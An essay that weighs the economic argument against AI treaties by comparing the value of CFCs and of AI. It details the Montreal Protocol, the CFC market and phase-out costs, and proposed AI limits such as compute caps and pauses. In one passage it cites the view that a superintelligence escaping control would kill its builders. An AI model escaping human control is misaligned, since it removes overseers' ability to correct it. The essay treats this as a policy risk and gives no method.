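# The Economic Weight of AI and of CFCs: What It Means for Agreeing Limits

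## The ozone treaty and the economic argument about AI

The Montreal Protocol is a 1987 treaty under which the world's countries stopped making chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), industrial chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Every member of the United Nations has ratified it. People who want states to limit AI development often cite the treaty as evidence that governments can agree to give up a useful and profitable technology because it is dangerous.

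A common reply is that CFCs were a small business and AI is becoming a very large one, so states will be less willing to give up AI. The strength of this reply depends on the economic value of CFCs and AI, and on how much of that value a restriction would remove.

### CFCs and the treaty

CFCs are molecules of carbon, chlorine and fluorine. Industry valued them because they are nontoxic and react with almost nothing. Companies used them to cool refrigerators and air conditioners, propel sprays, make insulating foam and clean electronic parts. Factories were making more than a million tons a year when negotiators adopted the treaty, according to the Los Angeles Times article *46 Nations Agree on Pact to Protect Ozone Layer*.

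The inertness is also the problem. Nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks a CFC molecule down, so over the years it drifts up into the stratosphere, roughly nine to 30 miles above the ground. There, ultraviolet light splits off a chlorine atom, which reacts with ozone (O₃) in two stages:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine comes out of the second reaction unchanged and can react with more ozone, so a single atom can destroy many ozone molecules. Ozone blocks nearly all the sun's harmful ultraviolet radiation, and losing it means more skin cancer and probably damage to crops and to life near the sea surface. The rule of thumb in 1987 was that each 1% of ozone lost lets through 2% more ultraviolet.

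The chemists F. Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina proposed this mechanism in 1974, and CFC makers disputed the evidence well into the 1980s. In 1985 British scientists reported abnormally low ozone over Antarctica. This "hole" returned every spring, when about 40% of the ozone disappeared over an area the size of the United States. Rowland told the Los Angeles Times that the hole "changed everything", because governments then accepted that there was a problem.

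Representatives of 46 countries adopted the treaty on 16 September 1987. Industrial countries agreed to freeze their consumption of CFCs at the 1986 level from July 1989 (the newspaper gave July 1990), cut it by 20% by mid-1994, and cut it by a further 30% by mid-1999, for a total cut of 50%. The United States had asked for 95%. The treaty also had loopholes. Developing countries had a ten-year grace period, the Soviet Union could finish the CFC plants it was building, and industrial countries could raise production by 15% if they exported to developing ones. David Doniger of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, estimated that the real reduction would be about 35%.

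The parties met again in London in 1990 and replaced the 50% cut with a full phase-out by 2000. They later moved the deadline up to 1996 for industrial countries. Developing countries had until 2010 and received money from a fund set up for them. A few "essential uses" without a substitute, such as asthma inhalers, stayed exempt for a time. Mostafa Tolba, who led the UN's environment programme during the negotiations, called Montreal a "start and strengthen" agreement, according to *Climate action whose time is here* in The New Indian Express.

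The treaty worked. Scientists expect ozone to return to its 1980 level around 2040 over most of the world and around 2066 over Antarctica. A 2026 fact sheet from the environmental policy institute IGSD, *Montreal Protocol Is Successfully Tackling Climate Threat After Saving Ozone Layer*, cites a US government estimate that the treaty will prevent about 443 million cases of skin cancer among Americans born between 1890 and 2100.

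### The limits that people propose for AI

No comparable treaty on AI exists. On 23 November 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The limits proposed for such a framework range from delays of a few weeks to a permanent ban.

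Delays are the mildest. Dario Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, one of the leading AI developers. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models so that safety work can keep up. In November he proposed legislation to that end. As La Nación summarises it in *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*, the law would impose a waiting period of 60 to 90 days to stop a model from going on to build its own successor without human involvement. Regulators could also block models that pass certain levels of capability without matching safeguards. Anthropic meanwhile put off training its own next model by at least six weeks. The leaders of OpenAI, its main rival, suggested a different kind of limit on the same day, one on how far an AI system's intelligence may exceed that of humans, according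 to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*

A cap on computing power goes further. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose researchers expect superhuman AI built with present methods to end in catastrophe, has drafted an agreement for the United States and China to sign first. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) gives the thresholds in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Inspectors would monitor any training run above 10²² FLOP, and the agreement would prohibit any run above 10²⁴. By 2025 developers had already trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, over ten times that limit, starting with GPT-4 in 2023. The draft also restricts research into better training methods and more efficient chips.

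A cap on training computation can be temporary. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, studies one that the signatories would raise in steps once they judged it safe. He observes that most proposals would eventually end the restrictions, because broad limits would mean giving up the benefits of further development.

Other possible limits include pauses and bans. In *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* (Nautilus), Berkeley professors William Fithian and Wesley Holliday described a pause of perhaps ten years, during which chip makers would stop producing chips that can train new frontier models. They would instead make "inference-only" chips, which run existing models but are of no practical use for training. In September 2026, US lawmakers introduced a bill in Congress to ban superintelligence permanently (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI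 'superintelligence'*).

Advocates of international limits on AI cite the ozone treaty mostly to show that such limits are possible. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), a proposal for international oversight of advanced AI, ends by citing the CFC phase-out as a precedent. A forum post by alexbaxter1 proposes a treaty modelled on the Montreal Protocol because advanced chips, like CFCs, come from a concentrated supply chain that outsiders could check. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk about an earlier MIRI draft, lists the protocol beside the nuclear, chemical and biological weapons treaties. He uses the list to answer people who think that governing AI is a crazy idea, not to prove that it would be normal or easy.

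Finke gives a more specific reason. He argues that AI, like nuclear and biological weapons, poses a risk of human extinction, but that restraining it, like environmental regulation, may require states to forgo economic benefits. Montreal is therefore a closer comparison on cost than most of the arms treaties, which restrict things with little commercial use.

### The argument in four steps

Scher also names the weak point of his own precedent. The market for CFCs around 1987 was on the order of $10 billion, he says, whereas the stock of Nvidia, the company that designs most AI chips, was worth $4 trillion when he spoke. He guesses that the AI industry is about one and a half orders of magnitude larger, or roughly thirty times, with wide error bars. Spelled out, the argument that follows from this goes:

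1. CFCs mattered little to the economy.
2. AI matters far more, or people expect it to.
3. The more a restriction costs, the less likely states are to accept it and to keep to it.
4. Therefore there is less room for limits on AI than there was for limits on CFCs.

The economic argument is serious. CFCs were a minor product, yet the United States got only about half the cut it wanted at Montreal. Much more money is at stake in AI. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in a single stock-market listing in November 2026, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). The hoped-for benefits are larger still. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years and greatly speed up economic growth. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but governments that believe even part of it will think hard before giving up those benefits in a treaty.

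Cost also affects whether a limit would last. Finke expects companies with a stake in frontier AI to put substantial effort into meeting whatever condition would loosen an agreement, whether or not the danger had passed. The more money they stood to make from loosening it, the harder they would presumably try.

The United States and China are the two governments that matter most. BetaKit notes in *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* that neither has so far signed even the Paris call for AI safety and security, a November 2026 declaration about testing and disclosure. This fits the economic argument, but rivalry between the two countries would explain it just as well.

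### Where the steps could fail

The first two steps compare economic importance, which the usual figures measure badly. Scher compares a year's sales of a chemical with a company's stock value, which reflects investors' expectations of all its future profits. The stock value is 400 times the sales, but Scher himself estimates the gap in economic importance at about thirtyfold, so the figures constrain the answer only loosely.

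Comparing sales with sales would be fairer, but sales can still mislead. A manufacturer may spend little on refrigerant but be unable to sell refrigerators without it. CFCs may therefore have mattered more than their price suggested, and in 1987 nobody could be sure that replacing them would be easy. Du Pont, which made nearly a quarter of the world's supply, said it needed five to seven years before it could begin producing alternatives. Spending on AI could either understate or overstate its value. Users may get far more out of a model than they pay for it, but investors may be paying for profits that never arrive, and much of the expected benefit would come from systems that nobody has built.

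Even if AI is worth vastly more than CFCs were, a limit on AI would not necessarily cost vastly more, because states need not give up the whole technology. Under the Montreal Protocol, for example, states phased out CFCs but kept refrigeration. The cost of a limit to a state is the forgone benefit, which is the difference between what the state would have had without the limit and the best it can still have under it, including the cost of changing over.

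Several AI proposals have a similar aim. MIRI's draft explicitly permits narrow applications such as medical diagnosis, scientific discovery and industrial automation. The Berkeley pause would leave existing models in use. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, bars superintelligence but lists access to AI's benefits among its aims.

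It is unclear how reassuring this is. Scher concedes that more powerful AI is also more dangerous, so a limit might rule out the systems that would bring most of the future gains. Even a limit short of a total ban can be expensive. A ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP would prevent any company from training GPT-4 again, let alone its successors, while a 60-day waiting period might cause little more than a 60-day delay. Because limits on AI vary this much, a single estimate of AI's economic value can't show what a particular limit would cost.

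The claim that costlier restrictions are less acceptable holds only if everything else stays the same, and the danger does not. In the simplest model, a state gains from a limit when

*B* > *C*

where *C* is the forgone benefit and *B* is the harm that the limit averts, meaning the harm multiplied by the amount by which the limit reduces its probability. The economic argument is entirely about *C*. To take invented numbers, suppose one limit costs $1 billion and averts $3 billion of harm, while another costs $1 trillion and averts $5 trillion. The second costs a thousand times as much and is still the better bargain.

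Finke finds this pattern in nuclear arms control. Governments that believed nuclear war was an intolerable danger accepted international inspections that they might otherwise have rejected as too expensive or intrusive. President Kennedy reportedly put the chance that the Cuban Missile Crisis would end in nuclear war at one in three or higher. Scher adds that although a nuclear weapon gives its owner an advantage, a superintelligence that escaped control would kill its builders along with everyone else. A state that believed this would see little to lose in not building one.

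The reply depends on what governments believe, and this is its weak point. Finke assumes that the signatories would rate the risk from AI about as highly as the risk of nuclear war in the 1960s. He cites a statement signed by leading figures in AI rather than by governments, and he suggests that states willing to negotiate would probably share the view. The second point may be true, but it leaves open how many states would be willing to negotiate. Scher grants that not everyone yet sees AI as dangerous.

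People who take the danger of AI seriously still disagree about whether to pause it. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, quotes Amodei's view that stopping or pausing AI is "both infeasible and undesirable". Amodei argues that authoritarian states must not develop powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that developers can build AI safely. Lifland, who writes for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wants a pause in AI research as soon as possible, followed by an international deal. He thinks reducing the risk enough will take many years of slowdown, more than America's lead over China allows. The economic benefits are only part of this disagreement. Much of it is about how long it will take to make AI safe, which can't be determined from market valuations.

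Even if states have less room to agree limits on AI than they had on CFCs, they could still have enough for a waiting period or a temporary cap, if not for a permanent ban. Agreement also depends on each state whose consent is necessary, so a limit could benefit the world as a whole and still fail because one such state expects to lose by it and isn't compensated. The size of an industry doesn't permanently determine how strict a limit states will accept. In 1987 the parties to the Montreal Protocol would go no further than a 50% cut in CFCs, but three years later they agreed to phase them out completely.

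## The size of the CFC trade and of the industries that relied on it

Measures of the size of the US CFC business in the late 1980s range from roughly half a billion dollars to more than $100 billion, depending on what they count. The narrowest is what chemical companies earned from selling CFCs. A wider measure includes the goods that other companies made with CFCs, such as refrigerators and spray cans. The widest covers equipment that people already owned and that needed CFCs to run.

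### Sales of the chemical

Most of the trade was in CFC-11, bought mainly by foam makers, and CFC-12, the standard refrigerant. Both were also used in spray cans. The large Western and Japanese manufacturers, which reported their sales each year, sold 350,148 tonnes of CFC-11 and 398,363 tonnes of CFC-12 in 1986, or about 749,000 tonnes together, according to the UN climate convention's tables *CFC-11 Sales by End-Use Category* (UNFCCC, 2002) and *CFC-12 Sales by End-Use Category* (UNFCCC, 2002). Factories in the European Community made half of this total and American factories just under a third, according to *International Aspects of Restrictions on Ozone-Depleting Substances* (McDonald, 1989), a report for the US Department of Energy.

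The price is harder to determine because manufacturers gave large customers substantial discounts (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997, *There's Money in the Air*). In 1990, Congress taxed CFCs at $1.37 a pound, which was about twice the price of the product according to ILSR, an American research group. That implies a price of about 69 cents a pound, or $1.50 a kilogram. Limits on production had already begun by then, so the price may have been a little lower in 1986.

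The price in Canada in 1986 seems to have been similar. *Commercial Analysis of Chlorofluorocarbon Applications in Canada* (Fontaine and Fletcher, 1988) estimated that the country's 19,500 tonnes of CFCs were worth C$42 million to C$48 million, or US$1.55 to US$1.77 a kilogram at the exchange rate of the time. European prices seem to have been lower. *Social and Economic Implications of Controlling the Use of Chlorofluorocarbons* (Kendall, Bevington and Crayston, 1978), a study for the European Commission, valued 339,000 tonnes at 177 million European units of account, a forerunner of the euro. This comes to 64 US cents a kilogram, or a little over $1 in 1986 money.

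These prices are all typical of a bulk chemical. According to the U.S. International Trade Commission's *Synthetic Organic Chemicals* (1987), American producers sold 131 billion pounds of synthetic organic chemicals in 1986 for $59.5 billion, an average of 45 cents a pound.

The reported tonnage excludes some producers and some compounds. Kendall and colleagues estimated that the reporting companies made 92.5% of the world's CFC-11 and CFC-12 in 1977. UNEP, the UN's environment programme, lists Du Pont's subsidiaries in Argentina, Brazil and Mexico among those companies, so the missing production was mostly in communist countries. The Soviet Union alone used about 38,500 tonnes in 1975, and McDonald thought it probably used more by the late 1980s. If the 1977 share still held in 1986, other producers added about 61,000 tonnes that year.

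The main compound missing from the tables is CFC-113, a solvent that electronics companies used to clean circuit boards. The European Community made 66,000 tonnes of CFC-113 and the minor compound CFC-114 in 1986, according to Hansard (1988), the record of the British parliament. Japanese companies shipped about 65,000 tonnes. If American output was close to Europe's, the total was around 200,000 tonnes. Solvents probably cost more than refrigerants, so the calculation below allows for prices up to twice as high.

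| | Tonnes, 1986 | Price per kg | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFC-11 and CFC-12, reporting companies | 749,000 | $1.50 | $1.12 billion |
| CFC-11 and CFC-12, other producers | 61,000 | $1.50 | $0.09 billion |
| CFC-113 and CFC-114 | 200,000 | $1.50–3.00 | $0.30–0.60 billion |
| Total | 1,010,000 | | $1.5–1.8 billion |

The total tonnage matches the million tons a year that newspapers reported in 1987. The estimated value of the trade depends more on the assumed price than on the output of producers that did not report. The trade would have been worth about $1.1 billion at the European price and about $2.1 billion at the top of the Canadian range, again with solvents at double the price. Doubling the unreported share of CFC-11 and CFC-12 would add only about $0.1 billion. Maxwell and Briscoe's description of CFCs as a "billion-dollar-a-year product" is therefore about right, if slightly low.

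CFC sales in 1986 came to about 0.01% of world output, which was roughly $15 trillion. The American share of the trade, about a third, was worth over $500 million. That was also about 0.01% of US GDP, and around 1% of sales by US makers of synthetic organic chemicals. In the mid-1970s, Du Pont had more than half of American CFC capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's. If it kept that world share, its CFC sales in 1986 were around $400 million.

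Scher's rough figure of $10 billion is therefore about six times too high for the chemical itself. By this measure, the CFC business was even smaller than people who make the economic argument about AI assume.

### Goods made with CFCs

Households generally bought products that contained CFCs or were made with them, rather than the chemicals themselves. The first three columns of the table below combine the reporting companies' sales of CFC-11 and CFC-12. The last column gives Fontaine and Fletcher's estimates of how much CFCs contributed to Canadian companies' direct manufacturing costs. The categories differ slightly between the two sources, and rigid and flexible foams correspond only roughly to closed-cell and open-cell foams.

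| Use | Tonnes, 1986 | Share of sales | CFCs as a share of manufacturing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refrigeration and air conditioning | 224,000 | 30% | Well under 1% |
| Aerosol sprays | 224,000 | 30% | 20–80% |
| Closed-cell (rigid) foams | 168,000 | 22% | 2–15% |
| Open-cell (flexible) foams | 86,000 | 11% | Under 1% |
| Other | 47,000 | 6% | 40–80% |

Ten years earlier the same companies had sold almost the same amount, but 58% of it went into spray cans. The United States banned most CFC aerosols in 1978, and growth in foams and cooling then made up for the lost sales. By the time of the Montreal negotiations, a larger share of sales was for products that people kept for years.

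The main uses of CFCs also differed between countries. Over half of the CFC-11 and CFC-12 that Europeans used in 1986 still went into aerosols. Japan used more CFCs for cleaning than for anything else, 62,000 of its 133,000 tonnes. McDonald notes that the treaty's trade rules might eventually cover televisions, video recorders and computers, because factories made them with CFCs even though the finished goods contained none. Counting all such products as "dependent" on CFCs would include much of the electronics industry.

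The cost column helps explain why the chemical's sales are a poor guide to its importance. If refrigerant accounts for less than 1% of the cost of a refrigerator, each dollar of refrigerant goes into more than $100 worth of equipment. If a third of the CFCs sold for cooling in 1986 went into new machines and the rest into repairs, about $110 million worth of CFCs went into more than $11 billion worth of equipment that year. Because refrigerant was such a small share of the cost, appliance makers could accept a much more expensive one, as long as they could get it.

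Studies from the time show a similar gap in employment. Producing and supplying CFCs employed 146 people in Canada, while the industries that used them employed about 20,000, not counting car assembly and solvents. In the European Community, Kendall and colleagues counted about 2,300 jobs in CFC manufacture and 43,000 in aerosols. European aerosol sales in 1977 came to 2.1 billion units of account, and the CFCs in the cans were worth roughly 90 million, about 4% of that.

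In 1975 a Du Pont spokesman estimated that industries directly relevant to CFCs contributed more than $8 billion a year to the American economy and employed more than 200,000 people, which was about 0.5% of US GDP and 0.2% of employment at the time. The two shares are somewhat hard to reconcile, since they imply that these workers each produced twice the national average. Some of them may have, but the $8 billion may also have included materials the companies bought from others, which GDP would not count as their contribution.

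Industry's claims from just before and after the treaty were of similar size. In 1989 McDonald, citing Kevin Fay, who ran the main industry lobby, wrote of billions of dollars' worth of American products and perhaps hundreds of thousands of jobs. If goods that depended on CFCs had kept the 0.5% share that Du Pont claimed, they would have been worth about $22 billion in 1986. This is only a projection from a lobbying figure, but it is about forty times American sales of CFCs.

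### Equipment already in use

The Los Angeles Times (1990) reported that more than $135 billion worth of equipment in the United States depended on CFCs. *The High Cost of Cool* (Lieberman, 2010), a critique of the phase-out, puts the value of air-conditioning and refrigeration equipment alone at over $100 billion. Each figure is equivalent to about 2% of US GDP in 1990.

Comparing these figures with GDP overstates the equipment's economic weight, however, because GDP measures one year's production and the equipment had accumulated over many years. If a typical machine lasted 15 to 20 years, owners of $135 billion of equipment would have had to replace $7 billion to $9 billion of it each year anyway, or about 0.1% to 0.15% of GDP.

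Kendall and colleagues believed that designers could adapt most new cooling systems to other refrigerants, but that owners could not easily convert existing ones. A sudden end to supplies might therefore have forced people to scrap machines that still worked. In January 1990 the Air-Conditioning and Refrigeration Institute, a trade association, told Congress that the installed stock "cannot survive". It predicted shutdowns in supermarkets, office buildings and hospitals, according to the Cry Wolf Project, which collects industry warnings about regulation.

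The experience with large chillers, the machines that cool big buildings, suggests that this was much too pessimistic. About 80,000 American chillers used CFCs in the early 1990s. *Economy Affects CFC Chiller Phaseout* (Engineered Systems, 2003) reports that an estimated 38,800 still did at the end of 2002, although industrial countries had stopped nearly all CFC production in 1996. The treaty let owners retire their chillers when it suited them, and they could keep them running on recycled refrigerant, which Congress had exempted from its CFC tax. In 2002, owners replaced 2,215 chillers and converted only 379 to other refrigerants.

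Industry also forecast a cost far below the value of the equipment. When the US Environmental Protection Agency proposed rules to carry out the 50% cut, Fay predicted that they would cost industry $5.5 billion by 2010, according to the Los Angeles Times' *EPA Seeks Curbs on Ozone-Depleting Chemicals*. That is about 4% of the equipment's $135 billion value, spread over more than twenty years.

### Why industry preferred the wide figures

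In 1975 Congress was holding hearings on CFCs, legislators in a dozen states had introduced bills to regulate them, and Du Pont was asking for a delay of two or three years while scientists studied the problem. The few hundred million dollars a year that CFCs earned their American makers was a weak reason to wait compared with a threat to 200,000 jobs.

The companies that used CFCs also had more political weight than those that made them. Three companies supplied nearly all of Canada's CFCs, and about 2,000 companies bought them. When American regulators proposed in 1980 to regulate uses of CFCs other than aerosols, Du Pont helped to organise producers and users into the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, which Fay later ran. A coalition like that will naturally count the sales of all its members.

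The same organisation was still doing so in 2013, under a new name, the Alliance for Responsible Atmospheric Policy. Its *Fluorocarbon Industry Contributes $158 Billion To U.S. Economy* (2013) announced a study of the chemicals that had replaced CFCs. The study's author, Joseph Steed, was apparently the Joe Steed who had been environmental manager of Du Pont's CFC division in 1986. His $158 billion, about 0.9% of US GDP, covered the chemicals, the air conditioners and other products containing or made with them, and the work of wholesalers, installers and repairers.

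The headline presents these sales as a contribution to the economy, which can be misleading. A manufacturer buys the refrigerant, and its cost is passed on to the wholesaler, the installer and finally the homeowner. Adding up the sales at each stage counts the same refrigerant several times, whereas GDP counts only the value each company adds. The Trade Commission warns of such duplication in its own totals for the chemical industry.

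Even without double counting, $158 billion would overstate the loss from banning these chemicals, because people could pay to cool their buildings another way. A later industry study, the American Chemistry Council's *The Economic Benefits of Chlorine Chemistry in Fluorocarbons*, estimated that doing without the chemicals in the United States and Canada would cost $5.4 billion a year for cooling systems that would need other refrigerants, and a further $1.5 billion for substitutes and their upkeep. The total is less than a twentieth of the sales the Alliance had claimed for the United States alone.

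The wide figures do show roughly how much economic activity a ban would have put at risk if nobody had found a substitute. As substitutes became available, the figures became less useful for estimating the cost of a ban.

"A few billion dollars a year" describes only worldwide sales of CFCs themselves, and one or two billion would be more accurate. The goods that companies made with CFCs were probably worth tens of billions of dollars a year in the United States alone. A comparison with AI has to count the same things on both sides. CFC sales correspond to what AI developers earn from their models, and the refrigerators and foam made with CFCs correspond to the output of businesses that rely on those models. Comparing CFC sales with everything that AI might add to the economy would exaggerate the difference.

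## What giving up CFCs cost

The forgone benefit of a limit can be far more or far less than people were paying for the restricted product. For a limit on CFCs, it is

*F* = (*V*₀ − *C*₀) − (*V*₁ − *C*₁) + *A*

Here *V*₀ is the value to people of cooling, insulation, sprays and clean circuit boards when companies may use CFCs freely, and *C*₀ is the cost of providing them. *V*₁ and *C*₁ are the same quantities once companies have switched to the best alternative the limit allows. *A* is the cost of switching. The formula leaves out damage to the ozone layer because avoiding that damage is the benefit governments weigh against *F*.

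The formula does not include CFC sales. If a new refrigerant keeps food just as cold, *V*₁ equals *V*₀, and the forgone benefit is only the extra cost of cooling plus the cost of the changeover. If no substitute exists, people lose everything that refrigeration was worth to them beyond what they paid for it.

### Lasting and temporary losses

Ambler, who worked at Britain's Department of Trade and Industry, analysed these costs for a UNEP workshop a year before the treaty. *An Assessment of the Economic Costs of Alternative Regulatory Strategies* (Ambler, 1986) contains no monetary estimates, but it separates lasting costs from temporary ones.

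The lasting cost is a loss of consumer surplus, the value buyers get from a product beyond the price they pay. When a limit makes CFCs scarce, their price rises and some buyers stop buying them. A foam maker who would have paid up to $4 for a kilogram that was priced at $1.50 before the limit loses $2.50 by going without it. The loss recurs every year that the limit keeps the price up, and it grows if demand for CFCs would otherwise have grown.

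Buyers who keep buying CFCs lose too, because they pay more. But their extra payments go to CFC makers as scarcity rents or to the government as tax, so these payments do not make the country as a whole poorer. Ambler therefore leaves such transfers out of the total cost.

CFC makers can also lose producer surplus, the amount they earn above the minimum they would have accepted to supply the product. Ambler expected this loss to be temporary, though it might last several years, because workers find other jobs and idle plants would eventually have worn out anyway.

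Adjustment costs are temporary as well. They include reformulating sprays, converting can-filling lines, and scrapping equipment early. Advance notice reduces these costs by giving companies time to develop alternatives and let old machines wear out. Some replacements also brought new risks, such as fire from the flammable hydrocarbons in American spray cans, but Ambler found little evidence of what those risks cost.

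How much buyers lose from a limit depends mainly on how easily they can switch to substitutes. Each further cut also causes a larger loss than the one before, because buyers give up their least valuable uses first. In 1988 CFCs were so cheap that mechanics routinely let leftover gas escape when they recharged car air conditioners, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry*. Saving that gas would not have deprived anyone of air conditioning. If demand follows a straight line, the loss grows with the square of the cut, so halving consumption causes a quarter of the loss that ending it would.

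For the same reason, a limit on total use costs less than a ban on one use. In Ambler's example, one use is twice as large as the other, and the target is to cut the total by a third. Banning the smaller use would meet the target, but it would end valuable applications along with trivial ones. If demand is again linear and the most anyone would pay for a kilogram is the same in both uses, spreading the cut across both would cost buyers a third as much as the ban. The Montreal Protocol limited each country's total, which left companies free to look for the cheapest cuts.

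### The price of a refrigerator

Maxwell and Briscoe report that substitutes for CFC-11 and CFC-12 were likely to sell for five to ten times as much as the originals. If a $600 refrigerator contained $3 worth of CFCs, the substitute would cost $15 to $30 and raise the refrigerator's price by $12 to $27, or 2% to 4.5%. An increase of that size would stop few families from buying a refrigerator.

Now suppose that no substitute exists, and that the average household would pay up to $1,500 for a refrigerator. Each household that goes without one loses $900. American factories made 8.2 million refrigerators and freezers in 1987, all of them with CFCs, according to the Los Angeles Times. The example works out as follows over a year's production.

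| | Per refrigerator | 8.2 million refrigerators |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on CFCs | $3 | $25 million |
| Forgone benefit with a substitute | $12–27 | $100–220 million |
| Forgone benefit without a substitute | $900 | $7.4 billion |

The $25 million in CFC sales is the same whether or not a substitute exists, but a ban costs at least 30 times as much without a substitute as with one. Even with a substitute, the lost benefit is four to nine times what manufacturers had been spending on CFCs.

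These prices are illustrative, but the actual outcome was similar. Maxwell and Briscoe found that a substitute that worked in existing designs had no major effect on the price of the final product, even if it cost several times as much as the CFC. Some makers also had to adapt their compressors and other equipment, which was manageable if they could do it gradually.

Spray cans were cheap to convert for a different reason. Manufacturers could use hydrocarbons or a hand pump instead of CFCs, and consumers could buy a roll-on deodorant. A substitute at five to ten times the price of CFCs would have been too expensive, because CFCs made up 20–80% of the cost of making spray cans. If a can cost $1 to make and 40 cents of that was CFC, such a substitute would have raised the cost to between $2.60 and $4.60.

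The same price increase gives a rough ceiling for the worldwide yearly cost. If users had replaced all 810,000 tonnes of CFC-11 and CFC-12 made in 1986 with chemicals at five to ten times the price, they would have paid an extra $5 billion to $11 billion a year, not counting the cost of switching. That is several times the $1.2 billion the CFCs cost, but less than 0.1% of world output. The actual cost should have been well below this, because many users had cheaper options.

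### Essential uses and the electronics industry

Some of the cheaper options were in important uses. The US Aerospace Guidance and Metrology Center repaired military navigation and missile guidance systems, whose parts must fit to within a few thousandths of a millimetre. Even the slightest residue on them could spoil a missile's aim. The centre used more than two million pounds of CFC solvents a year to clean these parts, according to EPA's *Benefits of the CFC Phaseout*. At the solvent prices assumed earlier, these would have cost only about $1 million to $3 million.

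The centre needed clean parts, but after testing other cleaning methods it almost stopped using CFCs. The EPA fact sheet does not give the cost of the conversion. It says that users often cut their costs while keeping up quality, because they found they needed fewer cleaning chemicals or none, but the fact sheet is a collection of success stories.

Electronics companies gave up CFC-113, the solvent they used to clean circuit boards, faster than Du Pont had expected. Du Pont hoped to sell them a new solvent, but in 1988 a promising candidate proved highly toxic to laboratory animals. Instead of waiting for another, many companies switched to water-based cleaning or to "no-clean" processes, which produce boards that don't need washing. AT&T planned to stop using CFCs by the end of 1994 and did so in 1993.

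The environmental manager of one large electronics company told Maxwell and Briscoe that a ban was coming sooner or later and that the company would be "better off moving at our own pace". Electronics makers were also used to changing their production methods. A solvent is easier to give up than a refrigerant, because it does not stay in the finished product and customers own no equipment that needs it.

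As a result, Du Pont lost the most profitable part of its remaining CFC business. Sales of CFC-11 and CFC-12 for sprays and foams also fell faster than it had expected. The company had been looking for chemicals to replace CFCs, but its customers only needed a clean circuit board or a foam cup. A forecast based on the price of replacement chemicals would have overstated the cost to these customers.

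### Whether the treaty produced the substitutes

Refrigeration was harder because most cooling equipment did need a new chemical. If chemical companies already had one in 1987, the treaty was cheap largely by luck. Sunstein's *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, which compares the ozone treaty with a later one on climate change, says American industry began to accept limits in 1986 apparently because it had made significant progress on substitutes. European officials suspected that American producers had developed substitutes in secret.

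Dugoua (2023), in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*, tested this by counting the patents and scientific articles that mention 14 candidate substitutes, which are chemicals similar to CFCs but with hydrogen in place of some or all of the chlorine. Chemists had known of such compounds for decades, and companies already made two of the 14 commercially. The other 12 still needed cheap production methods, toxicity tests and compatible equipment. Several producers began this research in the late 1970s but stopped around 1981, because they expected substitutes to cost two to five times as much as CFCs and saw no regulation coming that would make customers pay.

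Dugoua compared the substitutes with a group of hazardous air pollutants, which are industrial chemicals unrelated to ozone. Before the treaty, patents mentioning each group followed similar trends. From 1988 to 1992, the average substitute appeared in about 21 more patents a year than expected from the comparison, an increase of almost 400% over the pre-treaty average of 5.4. Scientific articles increased by more than 500%.

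These figures count a patent several times if it mentions several substitutes, as almost 40% of them do. Dugoua's second method counts each document once and compares the total with that for a weighted mix of pollutants that had followed the same path before the treaty. It gives smaller increases, about 135% for patents and 177% for articles. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, but it is large by both methods.

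Patents rose gradually after the treaty, and the increase became statistically significant only in 1989. This timing is evidence against a secret breakthrough. Once the treaty created a market, a company with a finished substitute would have hurried to patent it before a competitor did, and patents would have jumped immediately. The most frequently cited patent in the sample is for an asthma spray that uses one of the new chemicals, although the treaty exempted inhalers, among other uses.

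It is harder to show that the treaty alone caused the increase. In March 1988 a scientific panel organised by NASA, the American space agency, blamed CFCs for ozone loss, and governments tightened the treaty in 1990 and 1992. Dugoua's estimates deliberately include the effects of the later amendments and the national laws that implemented them. Consumer pressure is an unlikely explanation, because patents rose about as much for substitutes not used in consumer appliances. But the new science may have convinced companies that strict rules were coming with or without the treaty. Maxwell and Briscoe date Du Pont's turn towards substitutes to 1986, when it already expected regulation at home.

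The prospect of binding limits probably caused most of the new research, and the treaty made that prospect much more certain. Dugoua argues that governments sign agreements when they expect the costs to be low, and that even a modest agreement, if binding, can then reduce the cost of the next one. This fits the move from a 50% cut agreed in 1987 to a full phase-out agreed in 1990. It also means that forecasters could not have worked out the forgone benefit from the technology of 1987, because that benefit was not fixed.

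### Forecasts and later estimates

The industry's public cost forecast in 1987 was surprisingly low. The Los Angeles Times reported a figure of at least $1 billion for the United States, which the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy had calculated for a freeze alone from 1988 to 2000. That is about $80 million a year. The Alliance's director later predicted that the 50% cut would cost $5.5 billion by 2010, or about $250 million a year.

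The EPA's estimate was higher than either. Sunstein reports that the agency expected the treaty to cost the United States $21 billion in 1985 dollars. That was about 40 times what American companies earned from CFCs in a year, but only about 0.5% of one year's GDP. The EPA put the benefits at $3,575 billion, mainly because it expected the treaty to prevent 245 million cancers by 2165, more than five million of them fatal.

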